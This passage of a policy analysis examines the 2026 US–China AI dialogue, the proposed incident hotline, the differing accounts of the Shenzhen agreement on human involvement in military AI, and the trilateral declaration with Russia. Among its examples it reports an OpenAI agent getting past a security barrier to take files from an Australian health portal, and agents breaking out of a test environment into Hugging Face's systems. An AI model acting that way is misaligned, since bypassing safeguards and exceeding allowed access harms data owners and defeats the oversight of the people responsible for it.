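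The versions also used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, and said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text called it AI. Beijing may have accepted the term only for American documents, or the White House may have reported an agreement that Xi did not think he had made. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about what American officials later said Xi had accepted.

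Putting trade officials in charge probably made it easier to handle disputes over chips, which had quickly come up at Geneva. In 2026 Bessent and He were already discussing trade, so they could move complaints about export controls to another part of the same negotiation. This may help explain why the AI talks survived a new dispute. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

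The arrangement also has a drawback, because finance and trade officials don't command nuclear forces or write military doctrine. Neither government has said that its defence ministry takes part in the dialogue. If the dialogue is meant to build on the Lima principle, the people who would have to apply it seem to be missing, as they were in Geneva.

### A hotline with no published rules

Commentators compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV that "we" had discussed something of the kind, but did not say who "we" were. The original link between Moscow and Washington, which opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was an encrypted telegraph system, not a telephone. It connected two governments that each controlled their own nuclear weapons. AI incidents are different because a company may cause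 one before its government knows about it.

An incident in 2026 shows how a hotline between Washington and Beijing could fail. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data in June when a security barrier stopped it. The agent found a way into a government health institute's data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed the intrusion only during a review in August, and told Australia on 10 September. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital system, the hotline would have been no use for the first two months, because nobody in Washington would have had anything to report. Meanwhile, China might have concluded that the American government had ordered the intrusion.

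The channel would therefore depend on rules that make companies report quickly and on a threshold for passing those reports on. Neither government has published such a threshold. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

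It is uncertain whether the channel was even working. Rudd said in the CCTV programme, broadcast in early October, that as far as he knew it had begun to operate. But Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports Bessent saying in November that the two governments were still setting it up. Bessent's account is more likely to be right because he was negotiating the channel and Rudd was not.

A working channel could still reduce nuclear risk. A government that sees an unexplained attack on its warning systems during a crisis may assume the worst, and a prompt message could stop it from acting on that assumption. The government would have to believe the message, though, and the experts who met in Thailand had concluded that this requires evidence of testing. The announced agreement includes no exchange of such evidence about military systems, and Bessent did not list military accidents among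 the risks.

### Was there a November round?

Bessent and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke on 10 November at a New York dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that has run its own Track II dialogues. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

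Sputnik reported in its headline that the two countries had launched a new round of dialogue, but it quoted Bessent as saying that, at Trump's direction, "we have begun" work on one. He gave no date, delegation or agenda for any past meeting, and EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. He Lifeng had held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 6 November, but Xinhua's one-sentence report, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI.

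The governments announced a November round, but no public account describes a separate session or its results. The exchange may have taken place in Shenzhen, either between officials or as part of the presidents' conversation.

### What Bessent said the presidents agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, after returning to the United States. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, has him listing the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. He gave three versions of it within a few sentences:

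- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved

These are different promises. Suppose a general approves a week-long campaign in which software directs a thousand drones and picks every target. The general has kept the third promise, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but breaks the first if nobody reviews the software's choice of whom to attack later in the week. Some ships have defensive guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow. The first promise, read literally, would forbid this, but the other two would probably allow it because firing at one missile is not a major operation.

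China's account is much more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's view and attributes no remarks about AI to Trump. It doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

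| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The same clause in both governments' summaries | An American official's television interview | Xi's remarks to Trump |
| Role for humans | To control the decision | To be "involved" | To keep AI under control |
| Scope | The use of nuclear weapons | Major military actions, or any military decision by AI | AI in general |
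| Nuclear weapons | Named | Not named, though a launch would be a major action | Not mentioned |

Bessent's version covers much more than Lima's but requires human involvement rather than control, and someone who only passes on an order is still involved in it. It also doesn't define "major", and each government would probably judge its own operations leniently.

Beijing may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, since China's first summary of the Lima meeting was incomplete. A fuller one followed within hours, but no fuller summary of the Shenzhen meeting is known. Trump described the agreement more loosely than Bessent did, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump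 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Most likely, the presidents talked about human control, neither objected to applying it to war, and Bessent described this as an agreement. If officials had settled a text beforehand, as they had for Lima, at least one government would probably have published it. Bessent may instead have been describing a text that both sides were holding back. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be an obvious place to release one.

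A confirmed agreement on Bessent's terms would restrict both militaries more than the Lima statement did. Nobody was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces already use AI in ordinary operations. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued a strategy in early 2026 to make American forces "AI-first" in training, intelligence and combat. A promise that affects such uses needs definitions much more than one that describes what both sides already do.

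Human involvement also does little if the person trusts the machine. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo. The resulting report described the cargo as nuclear material, and American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. An officer prevented the boarding by checking the report again and finding that AI had helped to write it. Humans were involved at every stage, so all three of Bessent's versions would have been satisfied even if the boarding had gone ahead.

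### The declaration with Russia

On the same day, Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration. Its four numbered points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI or human control.

The nuclear point repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and includes a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it gives no date, agenda or list of measures. According to Reuters, Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding. Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in touch at working level.

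The declaration would have been a natural place to extend the Lima principle to Russia. Sullivan wrote that Moscow had resisted similar language in multilateral bodies. It may have done so again, but the text is short and covers many subjects, so perhaps nobody proposed it. Biden and Xi's commitment still covers only two of the three largest nuclear powers.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the declaration's nuclear slogan in 1985. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, with inspections to verify this. The five recognised nuclear powers endorsed the slogan again in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine and Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow in response. Repeating a principle is therefore a poor predictor of what governments will do next.

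There are faint signs that China has become more willing to talk about nuclear weapons. Before the three-way meeting, Xi restated China's support for eventually abolishing them but, according to Arms Control Today, did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Chinese and American officials have also met quietly in 2026, alongside international meetings, to discuss American accusations that China has resumed nuclear testing. None of these contacts is known to have dealt with AI.

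### Did experts help to revive the talks?

No official has publicly credited an expert dialogue with the revival, and no published document traces the new dialogue or the incident channel to one. The best evidence of access is the grant that paid for Brookings and the Hoover Institution to brief Trump administration officials. It shows that people from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had a chance to make their case, but not that Bessent or his staff heard it or that the briefings covered the measures the governments later announced.

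The choice of negotiators makes the older expert network less likely to have had an influence. Kahl and Hass had worked on security and foreign policy under Democratic presidents. Bessent and Greer are economic officials in a Republican administration, and He Lifeng's field is trade. The Tsinghua centre reported to Chinese government departments, but it is unknown whether any of those reports reached He's office.

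The content doesn't show the experts' influence either. An incident channel resembles their work on military accidents and Hass and Kahl's question about fake videos. But hotlines are one of the best-known ideas in arms control, and the Biden administration had proposed one to China in 2023 with no known prompting from the dialogue.

Recent events are a simpler explanation for the agenda. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, when Bessent talked to CNBC about the new emergency line, he also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the breakout. Runaway agents were at the top of his list of risks. The breakout cannot have started the dialogue, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk, but it probably made the channel more urgent.

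Technology executives also had more visible access to the leaders than the experts did. Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sat at the main table at the state dinner for Xi on 24 September, according to CCTV News. Nobody has reported what, if anything, they told either president about an incident channel. Still, any study of outside influence on the 2026 talks would have to consider companies as well as think tanks.

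The experts may have had an indirect effect through the Lima statement. By 2026 Xi had already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would have made him more receptive to applying the same principle to other weapons. Any credit the experts deserve for that depends on how much they contributed to the statement.
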